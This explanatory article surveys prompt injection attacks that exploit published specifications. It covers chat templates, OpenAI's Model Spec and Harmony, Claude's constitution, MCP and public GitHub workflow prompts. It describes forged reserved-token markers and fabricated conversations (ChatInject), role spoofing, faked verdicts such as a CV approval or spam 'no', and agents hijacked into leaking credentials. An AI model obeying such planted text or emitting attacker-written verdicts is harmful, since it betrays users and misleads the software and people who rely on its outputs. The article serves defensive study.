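# Prompt injection that exploits published specifications: forged authority and faked outputs

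## What is prompt injection, and how does a chat model know who is speaking?

Prompt injection is an attack on software that uses a large language model. Someone with no authority over the model writes text that the model obeys, often planting it in a web page, email or form that the software passes to the model. The attacker doesn't have to break into a server or steal a password.

In September 2022, Riley Goodside showed publicly that GPT-3, then OpenAI's main language model, would abandon a translation task if the text to be translated contained an instruction to do something else. A day later, Willison (2022) proposed the term "prompt injection" in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* and traced the problem to developers joining a fixed instruction to the user's input and sending both as one string. The phrase had already appeared on Twitter in May, but Willison's post popularised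 it. In November, *Ignore Previous Prompt* (Perez and Ribeiro, 2022) gave the problem an early academic treatment. It distinguished goal hijacking, which turns the model to a different task, from prompt leaking, which gets it to reveal the developer's hidden instructions, and showed that simple handwritten inputs could misdirect GPT-3.

In those early cases, the attacker talks to the application directly. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) describes an attacker who instead leaves text where a model is likely to retrieve it later. The victim is another user who asked an innocent question.

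Prompt injection is no longer confined to the laboratory. Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*, list a working attack that steals data from Microsoft 365 Copilot without a click from the victim, and a scan of 1.2 billion web addresses that found over 12,000 injections. They describe broad agreement in the field that developers can contain the problem but not solve it.

Developers publish much of what an attacker might want to know. A published specification is any public document or file that describes how a model's messages are formatted, ranked or checked. Whether reading one helps an attacker depends on what the model receives when someone sends it a message.

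### One sequence of tokens

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each with a number in a fixed vocabulary. It predicts the next token, adds it to the sequence and repeats. It does the same in a chat, which Hugging Face's developer guide *Chat templates* describes as still just a sequence of tokens.

The developer's code stores the conversation as a list of messages. Each message has content and a role, which is a label for who is speaking. The system role is usually for the developer's standing instructions (some models have a separate developer role for these), the user role is for the person's requests, the assistant role is for the model's replies, and the tool role is for whatever comes back from a search, a file or another program. A chat template is the set of rules that turns this list into the single sequence the model reads. For each message in order,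 it typically writes a marker for the role, then the content, then a marker for the end of the message. The markers are often reserved tokens, which are vocabulary entries set aside for this purpose.

After the last message, many templates add the marker that opens an assistant message, with nothing after it. The model continues the text from there, and that continuation is the reply. Hugging Face warns that if a developer leaves this marker off, the model may continue the user's message instead of answering it. So the marker in the text is the model's only indication of whose turn it is.

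The markers are also only a convention. Of two chat models built on the same base model, Mistral-7B, one encloses each user message in a pair of instruction marks, while the other puts a speaker label in front of every message. Either model performs much worse with the wrong markers. A developer can also leave the last assistant message unfinished for the model to continue, a technique known as prefilling, so text under the assistant label may not have come from the model.

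*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes how a model is supposed to treat the text under each label. User text comes from outside, may be hostile, and needs an answer. Assistant text is the model's own earlier output, which it should trust. Models that reason before answering also have a label for their reasoning, and they should act on its conclusions. Tool text is outside content that the model should use but never obey. Developers train models to behave this way, but nothing in the sequence enforces it.

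### A web page with a line for the assistant

Suppose someone asks an assistant to summarise a web page about growing tomatoes. The page's owner has added a line telling AI assistants to end any summary by recommending marigolds.

The harness, the software that builds the model's context and runs its tools, fetches the page. When the model starts its summary, its context begins with the system marker and the developer's instruction to be brief. The user marker and the request for a summary follow, then the assistant marker and the model's call to the page-reading tool. The tool marker and the full text of the page, including the marigold line, come next. The context ends with the opening marker for a new assistant message.

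The user's request and the marigold line both reach the model as tokens, and both are instructions in plain English. They differ in their place in the sequence and in their role marker, which on a long page may come thousands of tokens before the line. If the model follows the marker, the summary covers tomatoes and perhaps mentions that the page has a note for AI systems. If it follows the phrasing of the line instead, the user gets text about marigolds. The second outcome is called role confusion, where the model treats text as if it came from a source other than its real one. Ye and colleagues argue that phrasing often has more influence than the marker.

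The marigold example is harmless, but the same mechanism could deliver an instruction to forward the user's inbox. In 2023, Greshake and colleagues reported a real version of this set-up in Microsoft's Edge browser, whose Bing Chat sidebar could read the open page. Instructions on the page took effect even when the user couldn't see them.

### Direct, indirect, and not quite a jailbreak

Damianakis and Psounis give the definition some mathematical form. They write the model's context as C = ⟨s, u, d⟩, where s is the system prompt, u the user's message and d the set of data segments such as web pages and tool results. The attacker inserts a text x. If x goes into u, the injection is direct. If it goes into one of the segments in d, it is indirect. A fixed judge then decides whether the model's response R achieves the attacker's objective O against the rules in s or the intent of u, and the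 attacker looks for the x that pushes this probability as high as possible:

Pr[JUDGE(R, O) = True]

It is a probability because a model normally samples its output, so the same x can work on one attempt and fail on the next.

Greshake and colleagues list several sources of indirect injections, including public pages that a search will retrieve, code that a programming assistant will import, emails that a mail assistant will process, and images that a model can read. They also describe a route that blurs the definition of indirect injection, in which an attacker hides text in a snippet that a user copies from a website and pastes into the chat. The text arrives under the user label, though the user didn't write it and may not have read it. Such quoted text has no authority in the ranking that Damianakis and Psounis compiled from vendors' documents, but the chat template can't mark where the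 user's own words end and the quotation begins.

Prompt injection differs from jailbreaking, although people often use the terms interchangeably. A prompt injection overrides somebody else's instructions to the model. A jailbreak targets the model's safety training to get content the model would otherwise refuse to produce. Making a shop's support bot recommend a competitor is an injection, even though it breaks no safety rule. Talking a model with no system prompt into giving forbidden information is a jailbreak, because there are no instructions from an application or third party to override. Some attacks are both, as when a user message poses as the system prompt to unlock forbidden content.

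### Why it isn't SQL injection

Security engineers often compare prompt injection to an older attack, SQL injection. SQL is a language that programs use to query databases. A carelessly written program pastes a username straight into the text of a query. An attacker can then supply a username containing a quotation mark, which ends the data early, and the database runs the rest of the username as a command.

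Willison compared prompt injection to SQL injection in his 2022 post and hoped the same fix would work. With a parameterised query, the program sends the command with a blank in it and supplies the username separately. The command's structure is fixed before the username is filled in, so no username can turn into a command. Willison wanted an equivalent for GPT-3, with one slot for instructions and another for data. A reader pointed out that an OpenAI model already had two such slots, and that injections in the data slot still worked. By April 2023 Willison had added a note that the idea looked "extremely difficult, if not impossible" on current architectures.

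*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains how the two attacks differ. A database parser applies strict rules to decide, for example, whether a quotation mark closes a string. A language model has no such rules for telling instructions from data. It infers the structure of its input while predicting the next token, so it can make mistakes that a correct parser can't. David C prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy". In security jargon, a confused deputy is a program with privileges that an outsider tricks into using on the outsider's behalf. He therefore advises assuming that someone will trick the model, and limiting what it can do.

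This difference also means that a prompt injector can succeed with a roughly correct attack, whereas an SQL attacker who gets the syntax wrong gets an error message. David C warns against filtering for known bad phrases because there are endless ways to reword an attack. So it isn't clear that an exact published format helps an attacker much more than a good imitation would. The comparison with SQL injection still partly holds for the software that converts text into tokens. That software is an ordinary program with exact rules, so a forged marker can behave much like a stray quotation mark.

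### Ranking the speakers

Developers' main defense against prompt injection is the instruction hierarchy, which ranks message sources to settle whose instruction prevails in a conflict. In the summary by Damianakis and Psounis, the model trainer's hard rules come first, followed by the platform's system prompt, the developer's prompt and then the user's message. Tool results, web pages, uploaded files and retrieved documents have no authority to give instructions. Vendors disagree about some of the middle of the ranking, such as how much weight the assistant's own earlier turns should carry. The central rule, which the two researchers take from OpenAI's published Model Spec, is that text from a lower source must not by default override an instruction from a higher one, no matter how authoritative it sounds. Developers train models to follow such rankings, but this only helps if the model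 identifies the source correctly. If it mistakes a web page's text for a user's message, it can apply the hierarchy perfectly and still do what the page's author wants.

### The attacker and the two aims

In attacks that exploit published specifications, the relevant attacker controls some text that the model will read, such as a product review, a calendar invitation, a shared file or, if the attacker is the user, the chat message. This attacker has read all the public documents, which give the chat template, the ranking of instructions and the required output formats. They can't change the system prompt, the harness or the server, and they can't see any random value that the server generates for each request. Damianakis and Psounis assume a similar attacker, who knows what kind of system prompt an application uses but not its wording.

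An attacker may try to imitate authority. A web page might contain a request for the assistant to send a file to a stranger, written to look like a message from the user. This is called role spoofing.

The other aim is to fake a required output, meaning a phrase, tag, verdict or record that a program or a person takes as proof that the model did something. David C gives the example of a recruiter's software that asks a model to score each CV against the job requirements. A candidate hides an instruction in the CV to approve it for interview. If the model complies, it sends the software an approval in the expected form without really assessing the CV. Willison relayed an early case from 2022 in which a model acting as an injection detector gave a false all-clear.

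The CV trick serves both aims because the hidden line produces the false verdict by posing as an instruction from the recruiter. An attack can also serve only one of them. For example, an attacker who imitates the user may want a bank transfer rather than a false verdict.

### How researchers count successes

Much of the evidence on these attacks consists of attack success rates, the share of attempts in which the model does what the attacker wanted. Benchmarks differ in what they count as an attempt and as a success.

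*InjecAgent* (Zhan, Liang and colleagues, 2024) combines 17 user requests with 62 attacker instructions to make 1,054 test cases. The benchmark assumes that the agent has already called the right tool for the user, and gives it a tool result that contains the attacker's instruction. Thirty of the attacker instructions aim to cause direct harm, such as by unlocking a door, and the attack succeeds if the agent's next action is to call the harmful tool. The other 32 aim to steal private data, so the agent must fetch the data, which GPT-4 simulates, and then send it to the attacker. The headline figure leaves out invalid outputs, such as replies that break the required format, because they don't show whether the agent resisted the attack.

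An agent built by prompting GPT-4 fell for 24% of these attacks. The rate rose to 47% when the researchers began each attack with a stock phrase that claimed importance and told the model to disregard earlier instructions. With Claude-2, the same phrase lowered the rate from 11.4% to 3.4%. These models are long obsolete, but the results suggest that a crude claim to authority can also make an attack easier for a model to recognize.

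Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, let the agent do the whole job. They built four simulated environments (office work, Slack, travel booking and banking) with 97 user tasks and 27 attacker goals, which pair up into 629 security cases. The agent has to choose its own tools and may meet the injected text along the way. Afterwards ordinary code inspects the environment to see whether the money moved or the email went out. The researchers avoided using a language model as judge because a successful injection might hijack the judge too. They report three numbers:

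- Benign utility is the share of user tasks that the agent completes with no attack present.
- Utility under attack is the share of security cases in which it still completes the user's task, without harmful side effects.
- The targeted attack success rate is the share of cases in which the attacker's goal is met in full.

An attack counts as successful only if the agent does everything the attacker asked. One travel task required the agent to book an expensive hotel and also email out the user's personal details. GPT-4o, OpenAI's model of the time, often did one but not both, so the benchmark scored the task at 0%. In the Slack environment, where attackers control much of what the tools return, the attack success rate was 92%. Weak models can also look safer than they are, because an agent that fails at the user's task will often fail at the attacker's too. For these reasons, a rate from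 one benchmark doesn't carry over to the other.

One AgentDojo experiment tested how much it helps an attacker to know the names of the model and the user. An injection that addressed GPT-4o in general terms succeeded in 45.8% of cases. Adding both correct names raised this only to 47.7%, but getting either name wrong cut it to about 23%. This suggests that accurate information helps mostly by letting the attacker avoid wrong guesses. The experiment tested names rather than message formats, so it is at most a hint about how much knowing a published format would help.

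AgentDojo is still widely used. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) reports that it now has over 900 task combinations, and *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) tests 13 models from six providers in AgentDojo's four environments. Its creators did not intend it to be a fixed test. A defence that blocks every stock attack can still fail against an adaptive attack, one designed with knowledge of that defence, so good results against the stock attacks prove little. Newer tests are also harder for defenders. The evaluation in *StepGuard* (2026) pairs AgentDojo with AgentDyn, a benchmark with longer tasks in which some third-party instructions are helpful, so an agent can't simply ignore every instruction it finds in a document.

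Both older benchmarks mainly score what an agent does with its tools, such as moving money or sending email. A false approval of a CV involves no such action, so the benchmarks are better evidence on imitated authority than on faked outputs.

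## What do published specifications tell an attacker?

In the AgentDojo experiment on names, the attacker was told who the user was and which model was running. Someone attacking a real product can look up far more, including how its messages are laid out, whose instructions the developer wants the model to follow, and how its tools work. Sometimes they can also read the prompt that their text will be inserted into. The confirmed incidents involve prompts that developers left in public code rather than formal specifications.

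### Message formats

In March 2023, OpenAI published notes on ChatML (short for Chat Markup Language), the format its chat models then used. Reserved tokens marked the start and end of each message, and a header at the start identified the speaker. OpenAI presented the format as a chance to reduce prompt injection, because it showed the model which text came from the developer and which from the user. It also warned that developers who assembled the input as one raw string would let users inject their own markers, much as in SQL injection.

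In August 2025, OpenAI released a more elaborate format, Harmony, alongside gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, two open-weight models (which anyone can download and run). Harmony has five roles, and when instructions conflict, OpenAI ranks them in the order system, developer, user, assistant, tool. The format also divides the assistant's output into separate channels for reasoning, most tool calls and the answer that the user sees. Anyone who reads the Harmony guide therefore learns what a privileged message, the model's own reasoning and a genuine tool call look like.

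Much the same information is available for other open-weight models, whether or not their developers write a guide. The download normally includes the chat template and a tokenizer file, which lists the vocabulary and marks the reserved tokens. Users need these files to run the model properly as a chat assistant.

All this is less certain for closed models, whose internal format may differ. OpenAI mostly keeps the subject out of the Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave. In the first edition, from May 2024, OpenAI showed how special tokens mark a message but declined to discuss the token format further. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says OpenAI leaves out such details because they may change even when the desired behaviour doesn't, which is a concern about upkeep rather than security.

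Knowing the format also doesn't let an attacker control it. In OpenAI's design, the application always sets a message's role, and the model never generates it. An attacker who controls only a message's content can write text that looks like a marker but can't set the actual role field. Whether that text has any effect depends on how the software converts it into tokens.

### OpenAI's chain of command

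The Model Spec is more useful to an attacker for learning whose instructions take priority. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list four updates between September 2025 and August 2026. The September update gave OpenAI's fixed rules more authority than system messages, which had previously ranked equally with them. The October update clarified when a model may act on instructions in tool output. OpenAI kept the same order of authority in the December edition, and its announcement of the latest edition, dated 18 August 2026, mentions no change to it.

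In the October edition, OpenAI (2025) sets out the order as follows, from the top:

- **Root:** rules in the Model Spec itself and in OpenAI's detailed policies. No message of any kind can override them.
- **System:** rules that OpenAI can vary by product or by type of user, for example by age. It can send them in system messages.
- **Developer:** instructions from customers who build on OpenAI's models.
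- **User:** instructions from the person using the product.
- **Guideline:** defaults, such as tone, that context alone can override.
- **No authority:** assistant messages, tool messages, and any quoted text, untrusted text, images or audio inside other messages.

The bottom of this list doesn't quite match Harmony, which ranks the assistant above tools.

To apply the order, the model first collects candidate instructions, which are the instructions in the Model Spec and all unquoted plain text in system, developer and user messages. Each candidate takes the authority of the section or message that contains it. The model then drops any candidate that conflicts with one of higher authority, is superseded by a later message at the same level, or looks like a mistake.

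An attacker can conclude that root authority is unobtainable, because root instructions come only from OpenAI's own documents and any message presented as one is fake. But most attackers don't need root authority. Users are entitled to ask an agent to forward an email or make a payment, so text that passes for the user's own words is enough. Because later messages override earlier ones at the same level of authority, a successful imitation could also replace the user's real request.

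Text under the user label also doesn't always come from a user, even when nobody is attacking. OpenAI uses the role for what end users type and as a general container for other data the model needs.

### Quoted text, web pages and tool results

OpenAI's rule on untrusted data is a root rule. By default, text in quotation marks, JSON, XML or YAML, file attachments, images and tool outputs have no authority, and the model must treat any instructions in them as information. The wording is almost the same as in the May 2024 edition, which the blogger thezvi quoted in *On OpenAI's Model Spec*. The October 2025 text adds a dedicated block for untrusted text, which OpenAI tells developers to use where it's available.

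OpenAI also warns that without the block or one of the data formats, it may be extremely difficult for the model to distinguish an injected instruction from the developer's own. An attacker can infer that the easiest target is an application that pastes outside text straight into its prompt.

One of OpenAI's examples concerns a faked output. A developer asks the model whether a blog comment is spam and tells it to answer only yes or no. The comment promotes a cryptocurrency and assures any language model reading it that it isn't spam. The correct answer is yes. If the model answers no, the website receives an answer that the spammer has in effect written, in exactly the form the website expects.

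Tool outputs have no authority by default, but an attacker probably learns more from the exceptions to this rule than from the rule itself. For example, someone who asks a coding assistant to add a feature usually wants it to follow the project's conventions, which developers often keep in a file called AGENTS.md. The model receives this file as tool output, so OpenAI lets the user's request implicitly delegate some authority to it.

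The model then has to use judgement. It should ignore instructions that are clearly unrelated to the task and follow those that are clearly intended and low risk. If an instruction might be intended but could have serious side effects, the model should ask. Otherwise it should make its best guess and say that it did. OpenAI considers an AGENTS.md file in the current directory likely to be more trustworthy than a stray text file in the downloads folder, and says that a random web page deserves no trust.

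From this, an attacker can roughly infer that a planted instruction is most likely to work in a file the user would expect the model to follow, on a subject close to the task. OpenAI anticipates this in another example, where a user tells the assistant to apply the security procedures on a company wiki page, which someone has altered to call for turning off two-factor authentication. The user did delegate authority to that page, but the assistant should still stop and ask, because an IT department would not normally want this.

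OpenAI also asks the model to infer where pasted text begins when the user hasn't put it in quotation marks, and to treat that text as quoted. In its example, the user pastes an article on productivity and asks for a summary to send to colleagues. A postscript contains an instruction to search the user's email for social security numbers and forward them to a stranger. The assistant should write the summary and ask whether the user meant the postscript. This is sensible, but it relies on the model noticing that the postscript is out of place, and a better-disguised one would be harder to spot.

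### Text that claims more authority than it has

OpenAI tells its models not to let lower-level text influence how they interpret higher-level rules. It lists several forms such an attempt might take: an order to ignore earlier instructions, a moral appeal claiming that people will die, a logical argument that the Model Spec permits the request, or an attempt to talk the model into playing another character. The model should generally refuse to argue about any of these. Its own previous messages shouldn't influence its interpretation either, so an attacker shouldn't gain anything by getting the model to state a convenient interpretation and then holding it to that.

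A forged label should achieve little against a root rule, because even a genuine system message can't override one. For example, if a message in the system role announces a special testing mode in which the model should ignore its safety policies, and the user then asks for something that a root rule prohibits, the model should still refuse. However, this protection covers only what the root rules forbid, so an attacker who imitates a user can still ask for anything a real user could have.

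The Model Spec describes how OpenAI intends its models to behave, so an attacker can't rely on it to predict what a model will do. OpenAI says that its production models don't yet fully follow the spec, which it usually aims to write up to three months ahead of current behaviour. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents a suite of tests that measures how well models follow it. OpenAI released the suite, so critics and attackers could also use it to find where models don't follow the spec, but anyone with access to a model could write similar tests.

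### Claude's constitution

Anthropic published its current constitution for Claude, its family of models, in January 2026. It names three "principals", the parties on whose behalf Claude acts: Anthropic, the operators who build products on its API, and end users. They receive trust in roughly that order, but Anthropic says explicitly that this isn't a strict hierarchy. Users have some protections that operators can't remove, and an operator who asks for something clearly harmful loses some trust.

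Under the constitution, Claude should treat documents, search results and tool outputs as information. If a user shares an email containing instructions, Claude should take into account that the email contains them, but shouldn't follow them as if they came from the user.

Anthropic also tells Claude to be suspicious of unverified claims that a message comes from Anthropic. If text in the user's turn claims to come from the operator, Claude should be wary of giving it more than a user's level of trust. Claude can usually follow such text if it asks for more caution, since it would do the same for a user. On paper, then, posing as Anthropic is a poor way to unlock forbidden behaviour, but an attacker who only wants Claude to refuse a legitimate request would face less scrutiny.

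This leaves more to the model's judgement than OpenAI's numbered levels do about whether a request makes sense coming from a legitimate business or user. An attacker will find it harder to predict the result from the document alone, but a persuasive false context is more likely to succeed. The two documents don't show which effect is larger.

### Tools and harnesses

Agents also depend on public rules for using tools. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in November 2024, is an open standard for connecting models to outside services. A server lists its tools, each with a name, a plain-language description and a schema for the inputs it accepts. The harness typically passes this list to the model, which uses it to decide what to call. Anyone who reads the protocol can see that the model will read text written by whoever runs the server, and what format tool results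 take. If a harness accepts any correctly structured result as proof that a job is done, an attacker can learn from the protocol how to structure a faked one.

Some harnesses are open source, including OpenAI's Codex command-line tool and Google's Gemini CLI. Their code shows how the program builds the model's context and what it looks for in a reply. Documentation can reveal nearly as much. KernelTalks, a personal technology blog, uses Codex's documentation to explain how the program gathers its instructions each time it starts. Codex reads a global file first, then works from the top of the project down to the current directory, taking at most one instruction file from each directory. When two files conflict, the one closer to the current directory carries more weight because it comes later in the combined prompt. Developers need to know this to write the files properly, but it also tells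 an attacker who can get a change into a shared project which file matters most.

OpenAI also recommends a format for recording what an agent may do. It has fields for the permitted tools, the deadline and the maximum cost, so that software can validate and audit the record. Outsiders can learn from this what an authorisation might look like, but not whether a given product uses the format.

Attackers can also learn from system prompts. According to Lawfare, many leading models' system prompts, or summaries of them, are publicly available and generally set out the model's tone and its intended and unintended uses. The AI companies write these prompts, but a business that builds a product on one of the models writes its own instructions, which are usually private unless its code is public.

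### Prompts in public code repositories

GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, can run automated jobs whenever something happens in a project. A file called a workflow specifies the steps. In a public repository, anyone can read the workflow, and usually anyone with an account can file an issue (a bug report or request) or open a pull request (a proposed change). Many projects now use an AI agent to sort or review these submissions, and the agent's prompt is often written in the workflow file.

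In December 2025, the security company Aikido disclosed a vulnerability in such workflows. Rein Daelman's *PromptPwnd* reports it in jobs that used Gemini CLI, Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex or GitHub's own AI service. The workflows copied the raw text of an issue or pull request into the agent's prompt, according to Cyber Security News' *Researchers Hack Google’s Gemini CLI Through Prompt Injections in GitHub Actions*. An outsider could put instructions in that text, and the agent might then run privileged commands that leaked credentials or altered the workflow.

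Here the attacker doesn't need to forge anything, because under OpenAI's rules, unquoted text in a user or developer message has that message's authority. When the workflow pastes a stranger's bug report into the prompt, it turns the report from data into instructions. CyberScoop similarly observes that models tend to treat such text as instructions because it arrives as part of a prompt.

The public workflow file could still help the attacker a good deal. It shows which outside text goes into the prompt, the agent's task, which tools it can use, and often which credentials the job holds. The prompt's exact wording is probably the least useful part. Where the outside text appears in the prompt and what the agent is permitted to do determine whether an attack is worth trying.

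Daelman reports that the flaw affected at least five Fortune 500 companies and the repository for Gemini CLI itself, which Google patched within four days. The figure of five counts exposed companies, not thefts, and comes from a firm that sells security products. Google's patch covered only its own repository, so every other affected project had to change its own files. Aikido released rules for Opengrep, an open-source code scanner, to help others find the pattern in their workflows. CyberScoop reports that Daelman calls the flaw one of the first verified cases of prompt injection directly compromising GitHub workflows. Underhill (2025), in *AI Agents Create Critical Supply Chain Risk in GitHub Actions*, quotes a stronger claim from Aikido, that it was the first confirmed demonstration in the real world.

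The security researcher Aonan Guan later described a related attack, which he called Comment and Control. The attacker put malicious text in pull request titles, issue bodies or comments. According to VibecodedThis' *Researchers Hijacked Claude Code, Gemini CLI, and GitHub Copilot Using GitHub Comments*, the attack worked against Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub's Copilot Agent. A log from one of Guan's tests shows Claude Code leaking an API key, the credential that gives access to a paid service, after reading a specially written title during a security review. Anthropic and Google publish the code of their tools, so an attacker could see in advance how each assembled its prompt.

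All three companies paid Guan a bounty for the report, but none issued a public advisory or an entry in CVE, the standard catalogue of known vulnerabilities. This made the warning harder to find than the information needed to plan an attack, since security teams rely on those notices to learn which software to update.

The exposure goes well beyond these cases. *The (In)security Landscape of AI-Powered GitHub Actions (Part 2/2)*, by the cloud security company Wiz, reports that thousands of public workflows now run AI steps from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others. Wiz found widespread configuration mistakes, affecting repositories with a combined total of more than 200,000 stars (GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks), and some non-default settings that let outsiders trigger the AI step.

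### Why developers publish

Message formats and tool protocols have to be public for other people's software to work with them. A company that hosts gpt-oss needs to know how to mark up a conversation, and an MCP server is useful only if many different harnesses can connect to it.

OpenAI and Anthropic choose to publish documents describing how their models should behave. OpenAI describes its Model Spec as a tool for transparency and accountability, written mainly for people rather than for the model. Publishing it lets users tell bugs from intended behaviour and gives critics a specific text to object to. OpenAI says it has made many changes in response to public feedback, and that it put the text in the public domain so developers and researchers can adapt it in their own work. Anthropic says it publishes its constitution for a similar reason, so that people can tell which of Claude's behaviours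 it intended.

These benefits apply to the rules on authority in particular. If OpenAI kept its order of precedence private, developers wouldn't know that quoted text has no authority by default, so they would be less likely to quote untrusted text. Outside researchers would also struggle to show that a model had broken its rules.

Regulators want some of the same information. According to the Wikipedia article *Model specification (artificial intelligence)*, signatories to the European Union's voluntary Code of Practice for AI developers must provide a specification that includes the system prompt and how the model prioritises instructions. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed. But a company can give a regulator a document without posting it online, so the code is a stronger reason to write a specification than to publish one.

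Workflow prompts are public because the repository is public, and most of the benefit of that openness comes from the code around them. Yet they reveal more about a specific target than any of the formal documents do. The table compares how each type of document could help an attacker imitate authority or fake a required output.

| Document | What it reveals | Aim it serves |
|---|---|---|
| ChatML notes | How a message names its speaker, and where it begins and ends | Imitating authority |
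| Harmony guide | Role markers and their ranking, plus the form of reasoning, tool calls and final answers | Both |
| Tokenizer files and chat templates | The exact reserved tokens and the layout of a conversation | Mainly imitating authority |
| OpenAI's Model Spec | Whose instructions prevail, when tool output gains authority, and a suggested record of permissions | Mainly imitating authority |
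| Claude's constitution | Which parties Claude should trust, and how it should treat unverified claims | Imitating authority |
| Model Context Protocol | The form of tool descriptions, calls and results | Both |
| Harness code and documentation | Which instruction files the model reads, in what order, and what the program looks for in a reply | Both |
| Published system prompts | The wording of standing instructions and the model's intended uses | Mainly imitating authority |
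| Public workflow files | The prompt, where outside text enters it, the agent's tools and often the expected output | Both |

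## How can forged message markers make data look like a command?

An attacker can copy a model's published message markers into a product review or an email and wait for an agent to fetch it. The server's tokenizer, which turns text into tokens, determines whether the model then receives a real message boundary or odd-looking text.

### One token or six

Suppose an agent runs on Qwen3, a family of open-weight models from Alibaba. It reads a web page containing the twelve characters that open a new message in Qwen3's chat template. The page then goes through four steps:

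1. The harness puts the page's text in a tool message, and the chat template writes the real markers around it. The result is a single string in which the planted marker looks exactly like the real ones.
2. The tokenizer searches this string for the markers on its list of reserved tokens, and replaces each exact match with that token's number.
3. It splits the remaining text into ordinary words and pieces of words, and numbers those too.
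4. The model looks up a vector for each number. The vector is a list of values that the model learned in training, and all its later calculations start from these vectors.

By default, step 2 matches the planted marker along with the real ones, so the model gets the same token it gets at a genuine boundary. If the server turns this search off for outside text, the twelve characters go through to step 3 and become six ordinary tokens. Both versions convert back to the same twelve characters, so a text log can't show which one the model received.

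Whoever runs the server controls whether the characters an attacker writes become reserved tokens. Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Same Bytes, Different Authority*, tested version 0.11.0 of vLLM, a common program for running open models, and found that it turned planted markers into reserved tokens in both user messages and tool results. (Yan Zhan, the lead author, is not the Qiusi Zhan who led the work on InjecAgent.) Some hosted services avoid the problem by rejecting any message that contains these markers.

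### ChatInject

Researchers first used template tricks for jailbreaking, and the two projects usually cited are from 2024. ChatBug showed that departing from the template a model was trained on could break its safety training. Virtual Context inserted reserved tokens to make existing jailbreaks more effective.

*ChatInject* (Chang, Jun and Lee, 2025) applies forged markers to indirect injection. The attacker controls one tool result but doesn't know the user's request or the agent's prompt. In the plain version of the attack, the tool result contains an attention-grabbing opening followed by an instruction. The ChatInject version wraps the opening in a forged system message and the instruction in a forged user message, using the target model's own markers.

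Across six open-weight models, the plain attack succeeded on average in 5.18% of AgentDojo cases, and the version with forged markers in 32.05%. On InjecAgent, the forged markers roughly tripled the average, from 15.13% to 45.90%. The agents also completed fewer user tasks. Kimi-K2, for example, completed 71.5% of them under the plain attack and 35.0% under the attack with forged markers.

The results varied widely around the averages. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which uses the public Harmony format, went from 0.3% to 51.4% on AgentDojo. Grok-2 went only from 16.5% to 17.7% on InjecAgent, although it did worse on AgentDojo. Grok-2's template has only a light separator between speakers, and Chang and colleagues suspect that forged markers carry more authority when a template's real markers are clearer. If so, developers face a trade-off, because clear markers should also help a model distinguish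 between speakers.

The researchers then forged markers for the model's own reasoning or for a tool call, which usually made the attack even stronger. For Kimi-K2, a forged tool call raised the AgentDojo rate from 29.3% to 44.2%, but for gpt-oss-120b it lowered the rate slightly.

### A conversation that never happened

Jailbreakers often succeed by persuading a model gradually over several messages. An attacker who plants text in a web page can't do this, because the text arrives all at once and the attacker never sees a reply. Chang and colleagues got around this by forging the whole conversation. For each attacker instruction, they had GPT-4.1 write a seven-turn dialogue in which a user and an assistant discuss why this extra step is necessary and the assistant agrees to do it.

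Averaged over both benchmarks, these dialogues succeeded 13.8% of the time with speakers labelled in plain words and 45.6% with the target model's real markers. The paper's headline figure for this variant, 52.33%, covers only InjecAgent.

The forged conversation didn't always work better than the simpler forgery. On AgentDojo, a single forged instruction succeeded against Kimi-K2 in 29.3% of cases, but the conversation succeeded in only 13.9%. The longer text can make the injected instruction more convincing, but perhaps it also makes the forgery easier to detect.

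### Using one model's template on another

A template generally works best on the model it belongs to. On AgentDojo, attacks on GLM-4.5 succeeded in 20.3% of cases with its own markers and in at most 3.3% with any other model's. Qwen3 was also vulnerable to Kimi-K2's markers, which worked in 47.0% of cases, compared with 54.8% for Qwen3's own. Chang and colleagues measured how similar the templates were and found that an attack transferred better when the borrowed template was closer to the target model's.

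An attack that uses the wrong template can succeed less often than one that uses none, just as wrong names were worse than no names in the AgentDojo experiment. In InjecAgent, the plain attack succeeded against Llama 4 in 50.1% of cases, while attacks using other models' templates succeeded in only 14.0% to 40.5%.

Templates also transferred to some closed models, whose real formats aren't public. The gpt-oss template raised the success rate against GPT-4o from 6.4% to 40.1% on AgentDojo. The template of Google's open Gemma 3 raised the rate against Gemini 2.5 Pro only from 8.2% to 10.3%. Both closed models are old now. Forged markers may reach a closed model only as ordinary text, so the reserved token can't be the whole explanation. An attacker who doesn't know which model they are targeting can combine several templates in one text. This succeeded more often than the plain attack on all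 three open models tested.

ChatInject does not establish why the forgery works. A marker differs from a plain label in both its appearance and the token it becomes, and the main experiments change both together. In one appendix test, which Zhan and colleagues cite, look-alike characters replaced those in the template. The attack's success rate against Qwen3 fell from 54.8% to 17.5%, the same as for the plain attack. This suggests that the forgery works because of the token, but the look-alikes also changed the text.

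### The identity gap

Zhan and colleagues kept the text fixed and changed only how it was tokenized. They took 400 direct-harm cases and 400 data-theft cases from InjecAgent and put the same forged block into every tool result for a given model. The block closes the tool message, opens a system message containing the attacker's instruction, and then opens a user message. The researchers had the block's markers reach the model as reserved tokens in one condition and split them into ordinary tokens in another.

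Splitting the markers also makes the prompt 7 to 33 tokens longer, and unusual tokens can change a model's behaviour by themselves. The researchers therefore added a control, in which the markers stay reserved but ordinary words elsewhere in the tool result break into extra pieces until the token counts match. They call the difference the identity gap:

identity gap = success rate with reserved markers − success rate with split markers, at equal token count

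The table gives the results, with the gap in percentage points. The plain-text column shows results for the same injection with its role labels written in ordinary words.

| Model | Attacker's aim | Reserved markers, equal length | Split markers | Plain text | Identity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Direct harm | 97.8% | 39.7% | 51.6% | 58.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Data theft | 99.2% | 49.1% | 53.4% | 50.2 |
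| GLM-4.5 | Direct harm | 71.1% | 11.1% | 0.0% | 60.0 |
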